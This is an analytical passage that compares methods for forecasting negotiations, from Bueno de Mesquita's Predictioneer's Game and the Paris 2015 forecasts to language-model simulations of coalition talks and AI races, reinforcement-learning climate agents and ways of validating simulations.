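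A proposal asks for as much as the other side will concede without preferring a fight. Whether the proposal is credible depends mainly on the other side's flexibility, which runs from 0 for an actor who will not move to 100 for one who will accept any deal. As a rule of thumb, an actor with a flexibility of 20 will consider proposals up to 20 points from its current position (Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita 2015, in *Predicting Paris*, a report with the same title as the later article). Few actors score above 35.

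At the end of each round, an actor's new position is the weighted mean of the credible proposals it has received. To forecast the round, the program takes the weighted mean of all credible proposals and averages it with the figures for the rounds just before and after. Using the weighted mean is an important change from the expected utility model, which used the weighted median. Capability, salience and flexibility can also change from round to round.

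The talks end when the actors expect another round to leave them worse off on average. They can also end when an actor with a veto would rather stop. The actors look only one round ahead because nobody knows how many rounds there will be, and because solving a longer game for many actors would be too difficult.

Bueno de Mesquita calls some of the remaining rules heuristic, including those that set the cost of a threat and those that change the inputs between rounds. He does not spell them out in his 2011 article because he thinks other reasonable rules would work about as well. Anyone rebuilding the game from the article would therefore have to guess some of the rules, as Scholz and colleagues did with the older model.

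### An earlier test on European laws

In the same article, he tested the new game on European Union decisions whose outcomes he knew. Only nine issues had expert estimates of flexibility. For the 162 issues from the European model contest, he gave every actor a flexibility of 50. The table shows the mean absolute errors when all actors have equal capability.

| Issues | Predictioneer's Game | Weighted mean | Expected utility model |
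|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with flexibility estimates | 8.9 | 11.8 | 21.5 |
| The same nine, with flexibility set to 50 | 22.2 | 11.8 | 21.5 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 30.2 |

The game was much more accurate than its predecessor on most of these tests. Its advantage over the weighted mean is less clear, because that advantage depends on nine issues or on a subset that Bueno de Mesquita selected as closer to the conflicts his model describes. On all 162 issues, the game and the weighted mean were equally accurate. A Nash model by Schneider and colleagues had an average error of 19.5 on the same issues.

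Bueno de Mesquita attributes the weaker results to the missing flexibility scores. This is plausible, since removing the real scores more than doubled the error on the nine issues. His substitute value of 50 may also have weakened the results. If few actors score above 35, it makes everyone unusually willing to move, and a lower value might have been fairer.

The Paris study was a better test of the full model, because the team estimated flexibility on every issue and nobody knew the outcomes.

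### The forecasts and the outcomes

The experts answered an online survey between 9 and 20 September 2015. Of the 104 people invited, 38 replied, including researchers, negotiators, consultants and journalists. More than four-fifths came from the United Nations region that covers Western Europe, the United States and similar countries. The respondents marked the outcome they expected, not the one they wanted, on the same scales the models used.

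The next table shows the experts' average answers, the models' forecasts, and the outcomes as Sprinz and colleagues scored them. They reran the exchange model with the team's capability scores so that both simulations had the same inputs. This hardly affected its accuracy. The rerun had average errors of 24.4 points with all issues linked and 18.6 with trades inside groups, compared with 23.8 and 18.5 for the forecasts Stokman and Thomson had published in October.

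| Issue | Outcome | Experts | Exchange model, within groups | Exchange model, all issues | Predictioneer's Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 50 | 39 | 35 | 38 | 58 |
| Verifying emission cuts | 70 | 43 | 58 | 44 | 50 |
| Legal force of emission targets | 70 | 60 | 51 | 45 | 53 |
| Legal force of adaptation plans | 50 | 44 | 79 | 79 | 60 |
| Adaptation institutions | 50 | 52 | 65 | 65 | 67 |
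| Amount of climate finance | 20 | 17 | 41 | 60 | 55 |
| Who pays | 20 | 33 | 21 | 39 | 27 |
| Money reserved for adaptation | 40 | 30 | 68 | 53 | 66 |
| Loss and damage from climate change | 30 | 29 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Strengthening pledges over time | 65 | 42 | 43 | 30 | 35 |
| Emissions goal for 2050 | 10 | 29 | 58 | 69 | 47 |
| Emissions goal for 2100 | 80 | 33 | 86 | 91 | 85 |
| Assessing national pledges in advance | 20 | 42 | 9 | 7 | 47 |

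The simulations did badly on money. Stokman and Thomson's main forecast in October was about $375 billion a year, but the conference agreed only on an unspecified increase above $100 billion. The experts were almost exactly right, and Climate Home News' *What game theorists predict for a Paris climate deal* reports that 68 percent of them chose that answer. This is probably because they knew rich countries would not commit to a large figure, whereas in the models, the many poorer claimants outweighed the few governments that would have to pay.

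The experts were furthest off on the emissions goal for 2100. They expected little, but the agreement aimed for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Both simulations came close, and this was one of the best results for the Predictioneer's Game. But the data on this issue were poor. Neither Brazil nor China had a clear position on the goals for 2050 or 2100, so Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita considered both issues too uncertain to include in the forecasts they published before the conference.

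### Which differences are significant

The last table ranks the methods by mean absolute error. Sprinz and colleagues give all the figures except the one for the midpoint, which follows from their list of outcomes.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts | 14.92 |
| Exchange model, trades within groups of issues | 18.62 |
| Midpoint: 50 on every issue | 18.85 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.54 |
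| Individual experts | 20.75 |
| Exchange model, trades across all issues | 24.38 |

Sprinz and colleagues compared the methods in pairs with a sign test, which counts the issues on which each method was closer to the outcome. The only statistically significant difference was between the experts' average and the individual experts, with the average closer on all 13 issues.

That result was almost guaranteed, because the error of an average can never be larger than the average error. If two experts forecast 20 and 80 and the outcome is 50, each misses by 30, but their average is right. If they forecast 60 and 80, both are too high, and their average misses by 20, the same as their average error. The size of the improvement, from 20.75 to 14.92, is more useful because it shows how much the experts' errors cancelled out.

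None of the comparisons involving a simulation was statistically significant. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than the Predictioneer's Game on nine issues and less accurate on four, a split that chance would often produce. The game and the exchange model with grouped trades were each more accurate on six issues and tied on one. The version with grouped trades did better than the version with unrestricted trades on nine issues and worse on two (*p* = 0.07).

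Sprinz and colleagues take this last result as limited evidence that negotiators traded, but only among related issues. They suggest that different officials and ministries handled different subjects, which would make broader deals difficult. Restricting trades may instead have helped because the simulated trades were wrong. To distinguish these explanations, the team would have needed to score the model's forecast with no trades, which is the weighted mean of the opening positions. The program calculates that mean before the first trade, but the article does not report it.

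The more accurate version also fits badly with Stokman and Thomson's warning that handling issues in separate groups would make agreement far harder. In their text, they count nine potential obstacles in that case, up from three, although their table shows only seven issues without convergence. The conference nevertheless reached an agreement.

### Fifty on every issue

Forecasting 50 every time requires no data, no experts and no theory. It was slightly more accurate than the Predictioneer's Game and almost as accurate as the better version of the exchange model. On the 11 issues for which both models' users had published forecasts in advance, the midpoint did better still. Its average error was 15.9, compared with 17.1 for the exchange model with grouped trades and 19.3 for the Predictioneer's Game. (A footnote in the article gives 18.0 for the game, but this does not match the article's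 own list of forecasts.)

The midpoint's accuracy was partly luck. Because 50 happened to be the median of the 13 outcomes, no other fixed number would have had a smaller average error. A fixed forecast of 40 would have had an average error of 19.6, and one of 60 an average error of 22.7. The experts' design of the scales also helped. On differentiation, for example, 50 stood for a formula that took account of "national circumstances", which the United States and China had already endorsed in November 2014.

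Forecasting the same number for every issue also gives no information about which issues will have higher outcomes than others, while the simulations gave some. Across the 13 issues, the correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.56 for the experts' average, 0.55 for the exchange model with grouped trades, 0.45 for the Predictioneer's Game and 0.28 for the exchange model with all issues linked. With so few issues, even a correlation of 0.55 is only borderline statistically significant. Still, it suggests that the models captured some of the differences between issues, and that their errors came partly from forecasts that were too extreme.

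The simulations' forecasts also seem to have contained different information from the experts'. *Predicting Paris* (Bueno de Mesquita, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2015), a set of slides presented before the conference, gives a correlation of 0.65 between the two simulations' forecasts, but correlations of only −0.18 and 0.12 between the simulations' forecasts and the experts'. The agreement between the simulations is weak confirmation, because they used the same positions and both relied on weighted means. But combining methods with different errors can be worthwhile. Averaging the grouped exchange model with the Predictioneer's Game gives an error of 16.5, lower than either alone, and adding the experts' average reduces it to 14.4. That is only half a point better than the experts alone, and such combinations are easy to find once the outcomes are known.

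### Thirteen issues from one conference

Even if the issues were independent, 13 would be too few to separate methods of similar accuracy. One method has to beat the other on at least 11 of them for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A method that was better on two-thirds of all issues would usually fall short of 11.

The issues were not independent, because the conference settled them as one package. A government could accept a weak promise on money in return for a stronger emissions goal. Events could also shift many outcomes together. In late September 2015, after the survey had closed, the American and Chinese presidents issued a joint statement committing themselves to an agreement. Håkon Sælen, a member of the team, told Pashley that the mood in the room can shift during talks and that the models cannot capture this. If a change of mood makes every outcome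 more ambitious, a method that happens to forecast high will be more accurate on many issues at once, and the count will exaggerate the evidence in its favour.

The exchange model and the Predictioneer's Game differ considerably on which actors change position and why, even when they forecast similar outcomes. Arregui and colleagues had checked the actors' movements for European laws, but the team could not do so for Paris because the negotiations took place largely behind closed doors.

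### Intervals and dates

The Predictioneer's Game also produced a 95 percent confidence interval for each of 11 issues. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita published these intervals, but the 2016 article did not score them. If the intervals were accurate, about ten of the outcomes should have fallen inside them. Only three did, including one exactly on the boundary.

| Issue | 95 percent interval | Outcome |
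|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 50 to 66 | 50 |
| Verifying emission cuts | 30 to 68 | 70 |
| Legal force of emission targets | 44 to 63 | 70 |
| Legal force of adaptation plans | 48 to 73 | 50 |
| Adaptation institutions | 54 to 80 | 50 |
| Amount of climate finance | 35 to 75 | 20 |
| Who pays | 12 to 43 | 20 |
| Money reserved for adaptation | 48 to 83 | 40 |
| Loss and damage | 37 to 53 | 30 |
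| Strengthening pledges over time | 25 to 45 | 65 |
| Assessing national pledges in advance | 24 to 70 | 20 |

Several of the misses were small, and scoring the agreement differently could have turned a few into hits, but the intervals were clearly too narrow. Bueno de Mesquita has explained that he can test how firm a forecast is by running the model repeatedly with slightly different inputs. A range made this way reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

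The forecasts of timing also did poorly. The simulated talks on loss and damage, which covers harm that countries fail to prevent or adapt to, lasted nine rounds. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita inferred that the real talks would continue well beyond December 2015. They expected the talks on strengthening pledges to last into 2017. But the conference adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, with provisions on both.

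Sprinz and colleagues repeat the claim that the game and its predecessors are right more than 90 percent of the time, but its forecasts for Paris came within ten points of the outcome on four of 13 issues. Whether that record fits the claim depends on what counts as right. For example, the game correctly indicated that countries would adopt a binding agreement without binding national targets, even though its forecast on that issue was 17 points too low.

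### Scoring an ambiguous agreement

All these errors depend on the numbers people assigned to the text of the agreement. The team first asked 12 outside experts to assign them. Six responded, and their scores differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. These differences are larger than the average error of either simulation in its better version.

The team members then scored the text themselves, twice, with almost identical results. They list the article or decision behind each score, so readers can check their reasoning. But they had also made the forecasts and knew what each method had predicted. Their two rounds of scoring were consistent, but an outsider might have scored the text differently.

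Small changes in the scores can alter the ranking. On the last issue, the conference decided to assess the combined effect of national pledges, and the team scored this outcome at 20. A score of 30 would have raised the average error to 19.4 for the exchange model with grouped trades and lowered it to 18.8 for the Predictioneer's Game, reversing their order. It would also have lowered the midpoint's error to 18.1, putting the midpoint ahead of both.

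Some questions were unclear from the start. For example, the published versions of the finance question give different dates. The survey question was about the annual amount by 2020, Stokman and Thomson's report gives 2030, and Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita refer to the period beginning in 2020. A forecaster thinking of 2030 would reasonably name a larger sum, which may explain a little of the simulations' large error on that issue.

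Negotiators had reason to leave the text vague, because ambiguity lets governments with different aims all claim success. A member of one large delegation told the team that negotiators spent much of the next meeting, in Bonn in May 2016, working out what the Paris conference had decided.

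## Negotiations played by language models: a Flemish coalition, and states with AI companies

The team that scored the Paris forecasts had to turn an ambiguous text into numbers. Some recent simulations use text throughout instead. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, plays each actor, and the talks end in a written agreement. An actor's position is a document, such as an election manifesto, and an offer is a paragraph of argument. Nobody has to place the options on an issue scale, and the talks can produce an option the analyst didn't list.

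However, language models make the link between capability and influence less clear. Under the weighted mean, anyone can calculate how far the outcome moves if an actor's capability doubles. With language models, the modeller usually describes each actor's strength in the prompt, the model's written instructions, and no formula determines how that strength affects the outcome. The agreement might give a strong party most of its demands, split every difference equally, or show no effect of strength. The modeller finds out by running the talks and tallying what each party got.

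*Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (2024) describes an early simulation of this kind, in which each party was a language-model agent that adapted its strategy during the talks. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) added a way to trace each clause of the final agreement back to a party.

### Three parties and their manifestos

After the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, three parties formed a government: the nationalist N-VA, with 35 of the regional parliament's 124 seats, the Christian democratic CD&V, with 19, and the liberal Open Vld, with 16. Van Mulders and colleagues at Ghent University simulated the talks with three versions of Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download and retrain.

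The researchers retrained the model because developers build chatbots to be neutral and agreeable, which makes them poor partisans. A program split each party's manifesto into passages on single topics. For each promise in a passage, Gemma wrote a question that a citizen might ask and two answers, one defending the promise and the other neutral or hostile to it. The researchers then trained each party's version in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate the partisan answers, so that it wrote "we will" instead of "the party proposes". In the second, it learned from both answers together, which made it more likely to give the partisan answer and less likely to give the other. They added this stage because a model trained only with the first tends to return to neutrality under pressure.

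Before each turn in the talks, the simulation retrieves up to five relevant passages from the party's manifesto and adds them to the prompt as limits on what the party may concede. The simulated parties therefore start from the real parties' published positions, which leave out anything a party would accept in private but not put in print. Other researchers' estimates of positions from manifestos have the same limitation.

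### A lead negotiator from the largest party

In Belgium, a politician called the formateur, usually from the largest party, leads the coalition talks. In the simulation, the N-VA version of the model also plays the formateur, instructed to act as a neutral and realistic broker. For each of 22 policy topics, the parties state their positions, and the formateur drafts an agreement and revises it over four rounds.

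The formateur's prompt represents capability by listing each party's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power similar to the Shapley-Shubik index in the European Union research. The index depends on which coalitions are included in the calculation. N-VA has the most ways to build a majority in the whole parliament. But the three coalition partners hold 70 seats and need 63, and the government loses its majority if any one of them leaves, so an index calculated for these three parties alone would give them equal power.

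The choice of model to draft the agreement also affected the result at least as much as the power indices did. In early tests, Van Mulders and colleagues used an ordinary Gemma model as formateur, and the agreements favoured the moderate parties even though the prompt contained the indices. With the N-VA version as formateur, the stronger parties kept their advantage, and the researchers adopted that design. Because they chose the design that produced the balance of power they expected, N-VA's success in the main runs is weak evidence that the model used the indices correctly.

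### Tracing clauses and measuring influence

A second language model, Qwen3.6, compared each clause of the final agreement with the parties' opening statements and with the manifesto passages behind them. It then gave the clause one of five labels:

- **Kept:** a manifesto promise survived intact.
- **Weakened:** a promise survived in a diluted form.
- **Merged:** the talks combined competing promises into something new.
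- **Opening statement only:** a party's agent introduced the idea without support in the manifesto passages.
- **New in the talks:** the clause had no source in either the passages or the opening statements.

For example, a guarantee against forced school mergers came directly from N-VA's manifesto, but a target of spending 1.15 percent of national income on education appeared during the talks and had no source.

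A party's influence score is the sum of three points for each promise it kept, two for each weakened promise, and one for each merged clause it contributed to. Clauses without a manifesto source score nothing. The table shows each party's share of the points in three complete runs.

| Party | Share of coalition seats | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 43.7% | 37.2% | 39.1% |
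| CD&V | 27.1% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 33.0% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 26.6% | 30.2% | 27.8% |

The ranking was the same each time, and the shares were more equal than the parties' seat shares. The score counts a clause on animal welfare the same as one on the education budget, so it measures how much of the text a party supplied and is a poor guide to how much the party valued that text. It also cannot separate influence from what Brian Barry called luck. If all three parties wanted a policy, its inclusion is no evidence of their relative power.

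N-VA may have led because it had the highest power index or because its version of the model drafted the agreement. Its manifesto may also have contained more promises that were easy to copy. Running the talks with a CD&V formateur would help separate these explanations. Van Mulders and colleagues compared the clauses of the simulated and real agreements but not the parties' influence on them. They could apply the same tracing to the real agreement to check whether the three parties' shares were similar.

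### Comparison with the real agreement

Qwen3.6 also classified each simulated clause as present, partly present, or absent in the agreement that the parties signed in 2019. It classified 2,629 clauses across the three runs.

| Source of clause | Share of clauses | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
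| Merged | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Opening statement only | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| New in the talks | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| All | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

Forty-six percent of the clauses had at least a partial counterpart, but only one in ten was fully present. Many partial matches had the right general commitment but an invented budget, deadline or institution. Education matched best, and finance, which depends on exact figures, matched worst. Some clauses graded as absent contradicted the real agreement. In one, the simulated parties strengthened Unia, a body that fights discrimination, while the real agreement winds it down.

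The labels help predict which clauses are realistic. Clauses that first appeared during the talks matched least often, so a user could discard them before knowing the outcome. The differences among the other labels are smaller. Weakened promises had at least a partial match 47 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for ideas found only in opening statements.

It is harder to tell whether the negotiation added anything. Van Mulders and colleagues did not report the obvious baseline, which is to copy promises straight from the three manifestos and count how many appear in the real agreement. Kept promises matched more often than weakened ones, which suggests that the simulated concessions did not generally bring the text closer to the real deal. Merged clauses matched slightly more often than kept ones, so the simulated compromises may have captured something of the real ones. The comparison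 also gives only the share of simulated clauses that appear in the real agreement, not the share of the real agreement that the simulation predicted.

No human experts checked the labels or the matches. Two passes by the same model gave similar totals, but both could contain the same errors.

### Was the real agreement in the training data?

Google trained Gemma 3 on data up to August 2024, nearly five years after the Flemish parties published their agreement. The data could have included the agreement and years of news about the government's policies. Van Mulders and colleagues do not report testing whether it did. They also took the 22 topics from the real agreement and the three partners from the real government, so the simulation predicted neither.

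Their figures give some indirect evidence on whether Gemma was reproducing the agreement from memory. If it had been, the clauses without a source in the manifesto passages should often have matched the agreement. Three-quarters of those that appeared during the talks had no match, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. Ideas found only in opening statements matched 41 percent of the time, which is more suspicious, although the parties' agents could have learned them from manifesto passages that the search failed to retrieve. The training data may also have made Gemma more likely to keep the promises that later became policy, which would be harder to detect.

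Flanders voted again in June 2024, and that election offers a cleaner test because the parties of the next government published their agreement at the end of September, after Gemma 3's training data ends. The researchers mention the 2024 manifestos as a possible extension.

### Negotiators that never settle

The Flemish simulation ends in an agreement because the formateur drafts one. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) studies actors who have to reach agreement themselves. Five agents negotiated a regulation over fifteen turns, and an authority decided whatever they left unresolved. On each turn, one agent supported, opposed, conceded, made a counterproposal or left, and gave a short reason. The three settings were limits on bank trading with the industry divided, the same dispute with the industry united, and emergency cuts in electricity supply.

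A fixed rule, with no language model involved, classified how each run ended. A run counted as a compromise if at least 30 percent of the last ten turns were concessions, made by at least two agents. It counted as a consensus if support was almost unanimous at the end.

Andric tested four models under three conditions. In the first, agents replied without private notes. In the second, they used the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem in hidden text before answering. In the third, they kept a private notebook with five headings: their concessions, other parties' concessions, the state of the talks, their assessment of opponents, and open issues. One of the models, GPT-4.1, has no reasoning mode.

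| Setting | No notes | Reasoning mode | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading limits, divided industry | 1 of 60 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 60 |
| Trading limits, united industry | 0 of 60 | 0 of 45 | 45 of 60 |
| Electricity cuts | 0 of 60 | 0 of 45 | 53 of 60 |

The figures count the runs that ended in agreement. Stronger reasoning did not make the agents better stand-ins for people. It did not lower the rate of agreement either, because that was already close to zero, but it could make the failure harder to notice. In the electricity setting, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened at least one position in 93 percent of runs and never followed the same path twice. Someone reading a few transcripts would probably have found them realistic, yet all fifteen runs ended without agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn of every run, so varying the level of outside attention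 between runs had no effect on which type of action it chose.

Andric then tested why the notebook made such a difference. Longer replies, free-form private thinking, and notebooks that tracked other things, such as the form of the messages, did not produce agreement in the models tested. A ready-made summary of the negotiation did not help either, so the agents had to write the notes themselves. When the notebook's headings tracked the same things but did not use the word "concessions", all ten runs still ended in compromise. In the one clean test that combined reasoning with a notebook, DeepSeek reached agreement in 12 of 15 runs, so reasoning does not prevent a deal.

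Adding the notebook, a small change to the prompt, moved the simulation from far too little agreement to what looks like far too much. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs, whereas real negotiations of this type in the United States, where an agency invites the affected parties to draft a rule together, reach full consensus about a third of the time.

One objection is that refusing to agree may have been sensible, because an agent lost nothing by waiting for the authority. In reply, Andric ran simple scripted negotiators under the same rules, and those that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. This shows that the rules allow agreement, but scripted negotiators have no interests to protect, so it doesn't show that a bank would have been wise to agree. The settings assign no payoffs to the outcomes, so nobody can calculate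 which choice was better. No people played the three settings, and models newer than these four were available by late 2026.

### Students and models in the same crises

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six language models with groups of MBA students in the United States. The students had played four crisis exercises, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. In each round, they chose one economic, one security and one political action for each actor, from menus of three to six options. The models received the same background material and menus. The table gives the share of the models' choices that matched the students'.

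| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 33% |
| Claude | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen | 32% | 27% |
| Grok | 25% | 23% |

Random picks from such menus would match 17 to 33 percent of the time. The best models clearly beat this in the first round, but none did in the second.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models diverge from people as a crisis becomes more complex. Two features of the design could also explain the drop in agreement between the first and second rounds. The students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas each model had to choose for all the actors in both rounds in a single answer, without seeing those results. The wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, also lasted only one round, so it raised the first-round average but not the second. Because one model chose for every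 actor, the study compares judgements about a crisis and involves no bargaining between models.

All six models, like the students, chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations emphasised stability, coordination and reducing risk. The researchers take this as a sign that models may represent hostile or power-seeking governments poorly. That is plausible, but the most common category of explanation, about a third of the total, includes both avoiding escalation and deterring an enemy, and a hawkish government could easily cite deterrence too.

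### States and AI companies

An open-source prototype from 2026 uses language models to simulate a race to build advanced AI. Its four active players are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, each played by that company's own model. The governments of the United States and China form a second level above the companies. No model plays them, but their resources and values change with events, the companies' lobbying and the verdicts of a panel of models.

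The prototype represents each company's capability with numbers for computing power, money and influence. A company's income depends on its influence multiplied by its computing power. In each simulated year, the companies can send one another short messages, and then each chooses up to two actions without seeing the others' choices. They can buy computing power, invest, build influence, weaken a competitor, lobby their government, speed up the construction of power and data centres, or publish a message that shifts another actor's values. An actor's values are described by four scores for how far ahead it plans, how open it is, how much risk it accepts and how democratic it is.

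Panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini check whether proposed actions are allowed and score the results. The developers replaced an earlier set of judges that made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing resource limits.

In a few dozen runs of three years each, a simulated breakthrough in AI safety made the companies more open, and a partial government takeover of computing power made them hoard resources. Runs in which companies exchanged messages scored higher on overall prosperity. The simulated DeepSeek repeatedly became more open and democratic than its assigned values implied, and the developers are not sure why. One possible cause is the same agreeableness that Van Mulders and colleagues had to train out of their party agents.

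These observations are early and have not been tested statistically, and the scoring makes them hard to interpret. The judges belong to the same model families as three of the four players. They may have scored runs with messages higher because the companies used friendlier language, whether or not the simulated world was better off. When the developers changed the weight of good conduct relative to resources in the final score, the companies changed their strategies. The companies also always told one another the truth about their actions, which removes one of the main obstacles to cooperation.

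### The same kind of race with human players

People lie often in *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the same kind of race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, military and cyber power. On every turn, it chooses any two policy actions its players think of and divides its research effort among technologies. Teams commit to their actions at the same time and may keep them secret. A facilitator uses the scores, dice and personal judgement to decide what happens.

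Teams repeatedly stole one another's research, and companies promised governments to put safety first but often neglected it. Blocs usually formed along national lines. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI on the final turn, and the losing side in a race sometimes attacked to stop the winner from using it. Hurried agreements near the end often collapsed when a team secretly broke them. The best results came from early efforts to build trust, followed by treaties with strict verification. The link between communication and good results may be stronger in the prototype, where players could not deceive one another about their actions, than it would be among people.

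The rules account for some of these patterns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so games in which governments fall behind are not independent evidence that real governments will. A dice roll usually decides whether the most advanced AI is safe. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the analysis, and they filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups already interested in AI. The prototype's developers noticed several of the same patterns in their runs, but their rules also make computing power scarce and tie companies to rival states.

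Nobody can score either simulation against a real outcome, because the events have not happened. The simulations can still help planners find moves and weaknesses they had overlooked. For example, if a team in the game finds a way to break a treaty without detection, the treaty's drafters can fix that gap however likely anyone is to use it. The prototype can also repeat a run with a single rule changed, such as allowing the companies to lie, which is difficult with human players because they remember the last game. This shows how the simulated companies respond to the rule, but a planner would need other evidence that real companies would respond the same way.

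### Trained agents in a climate model

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) simulates negotiations without using language. Its model, RICE-N, links the economies of the world's regions to the climate. A program for each region learns by trial and error, over many simulated runs, to favour choices that bring the region a higher reward. Equations for the economy and the climate determine the consequences of an action such as a tariff, so the simulation doesn't need a language model to predict them.

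The researchers compared two arrangements, talks between pairs of regions and a "Basic Club" whose members commit to a level of emission cuts and put tariffs on goods from regions that do less. In the examples in *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), a club at level 9 must charge an exporter at level 7 at least 3, while a club at level 6 may charge an exporter at level 8 at most 2. Both figures are 10 minus the exporter's level, so a region that cuts its emissions more faces lower tariffs. Zhang and colleagues found that both arrangements reduced warming significantly compared with no negotiation, with a small loss of production and a fairer division of the costs.

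A follow-up study, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026), shows the incentives more clearly by using a simpler model with four identical countries. It scores each country by its losses from climate damage and policy costs, so scores closer to zero are better. If all four make the same effort, each scores −21.78. If one does less, its score improves to −21.69 and each of the others falls to −21.87. Each country therefore gains by doing less than the others. Making the countries identical isolates this problem, but it also removes the differences in capability that matter in real talks.

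The countries could propose agreements to one another each year, accept or reject them, and then decide whether to keep them. The table gives the range over three training runs for each penalty. The total score excludes the penalties.

| Penalty for breaking an agreement | Total score of the four countries | Peak warming, °C |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 |
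| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 |

Without penalties, the countries scored worse than the −87.12 they would have reached through equal effort. A low penalty raised their score above that figure, although they still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty stopped the violations. With a high penalty, the countries avoided ambitious promises, and their total score was worse in some runs. Peak warming was almost the same as with a medium penalty, so the harm appeared mainly in the countries' costs. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues do not present these numbers as predictions. The Paris Agreement relies on transparency and reputation to hold governments to their pledges, and the model includes neither.

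## How to test a simulation and read its output

Researchers use the word "validation" for several different checks on a simulation. A program may run exactly as described and still forecast badly because an expert misjudged the inputs. It may also forecast well for reasons unrelated to its theory of bargaining. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) adopts the simulation researcher Robert Sargent's standard that a model's output must be accurate enough for the model's intended purpose, in the cases it is meant to cover. By that standard, a model can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

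### Five separate checks

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Does the code do what its description says? | Run cases with known answers, and have another team rebuild the program |
| Do the inputs measure what they claim to measure? | Compare experts who worked separately, and compare their scores with documents and votes |
| Do actors move as predicted? | Record positions during the talks and compare them with the simulated ones |
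| Is the outcome right? | Score forecasts published beforehand against simple rules |
| Is it right for the stated reason? | Find a prediction on which rival explanations disagree |

Some checks on the code need no political data. If all the actors hold the same position, the program should forecast that position. If an analyst reverses the issue scale, the forecast should reverse too. Splitting Germany into two actors, each with half its capability, should not change the forecast. The split doesn't affect the weighted mean or the weighted median, but it can change the forecast of the expected utility model, because the risk formula adds up the challenges against each actor and two half-sized Germanys count as two challengers. The result could then depend on whether an analyst lists a government as one actor or as several ministries.

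Rebuilding a program from its description is a harder test. Larooij and Törnberg write that researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and that some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. The failed replication of Bueno de Mesquita's "Sultan" example fits this pattern.

Inputs are hard to check when nobody knows how the modeller obtained them. Scholz and colleagues point out that Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts depend both on his program and on how he collects and interprets experts' information, a step he had not described in the open literature. A good forecasting record could therefore come from skilled interviewing rather than from the program. Comparing the simulation's forecasts with the weighted mean of the same inputs helps to separate these two sources of accuracy. If the mean forecasts equally well, the accuracy comes mostly from the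 interviews.

The hardest claim to establish is that a forecast was right for the stated reason, because several processes can lead to the same outcome. The exchange model, for example, allows trades only where a proposal has at least two disputed issues. If governments concede just as much on proposals with a single disputed issue, trading within proposals cannot be the main reason for their concessions. A test like this can count against a theory even when its forecasts are accurate.

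### Four points of salience

A sensitivity test shows how much the output changes when an input changes. For example, suppose an expert scores the United Kingdom's salience at 94 instead of 90 in the table of ten governments and their preferred delays for car-emission standards.

| | UK salience 90 | UK salience 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective power at 4 years | 24.80 | 24.80 |
| Effective power at 7 years | 9.30 | 9.30 |
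| Effective power at 10 years | 33.60 | 34.24 |
| Share of the total at 10 years | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Weighted median | 7 years | 10 years |
| Weighted mean | 7.39 years | 7.41 years |

The change adds 0.16 × 4 = 0.64 units of effective power, less than one percent of the total, but this is enough to give the governments at 10 years more than half. Since nobody holds a position between 7 and 10, the median jumps three years. The capability scores match each country's share of the 63 votes in the Council of the ten-member Community, rounded to two decimals. With these rounded scores, the switch comes at a salience of 93.1; with the exact shares, it comes at 92.

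The mean changes by the added power times the United Kingdom's distance from the old mean, divided by the new total:

0.64 × (10 − 7.39) / 68.34 = 0.02 years

This is about nine days. A small change in one actor's weight can change the mean only slightly, no matter how evenly the two sides are matched.

Few experts could say whether a government's salience was 90 or 94, so an analyst with these data has no good reason to report a median of 7 rather than 10. Scholz and colleagues noted that the median is coarse, and were surprised that Bueno de Mesquita preferred it to the mean in a model that lets actors adopt positions in between.

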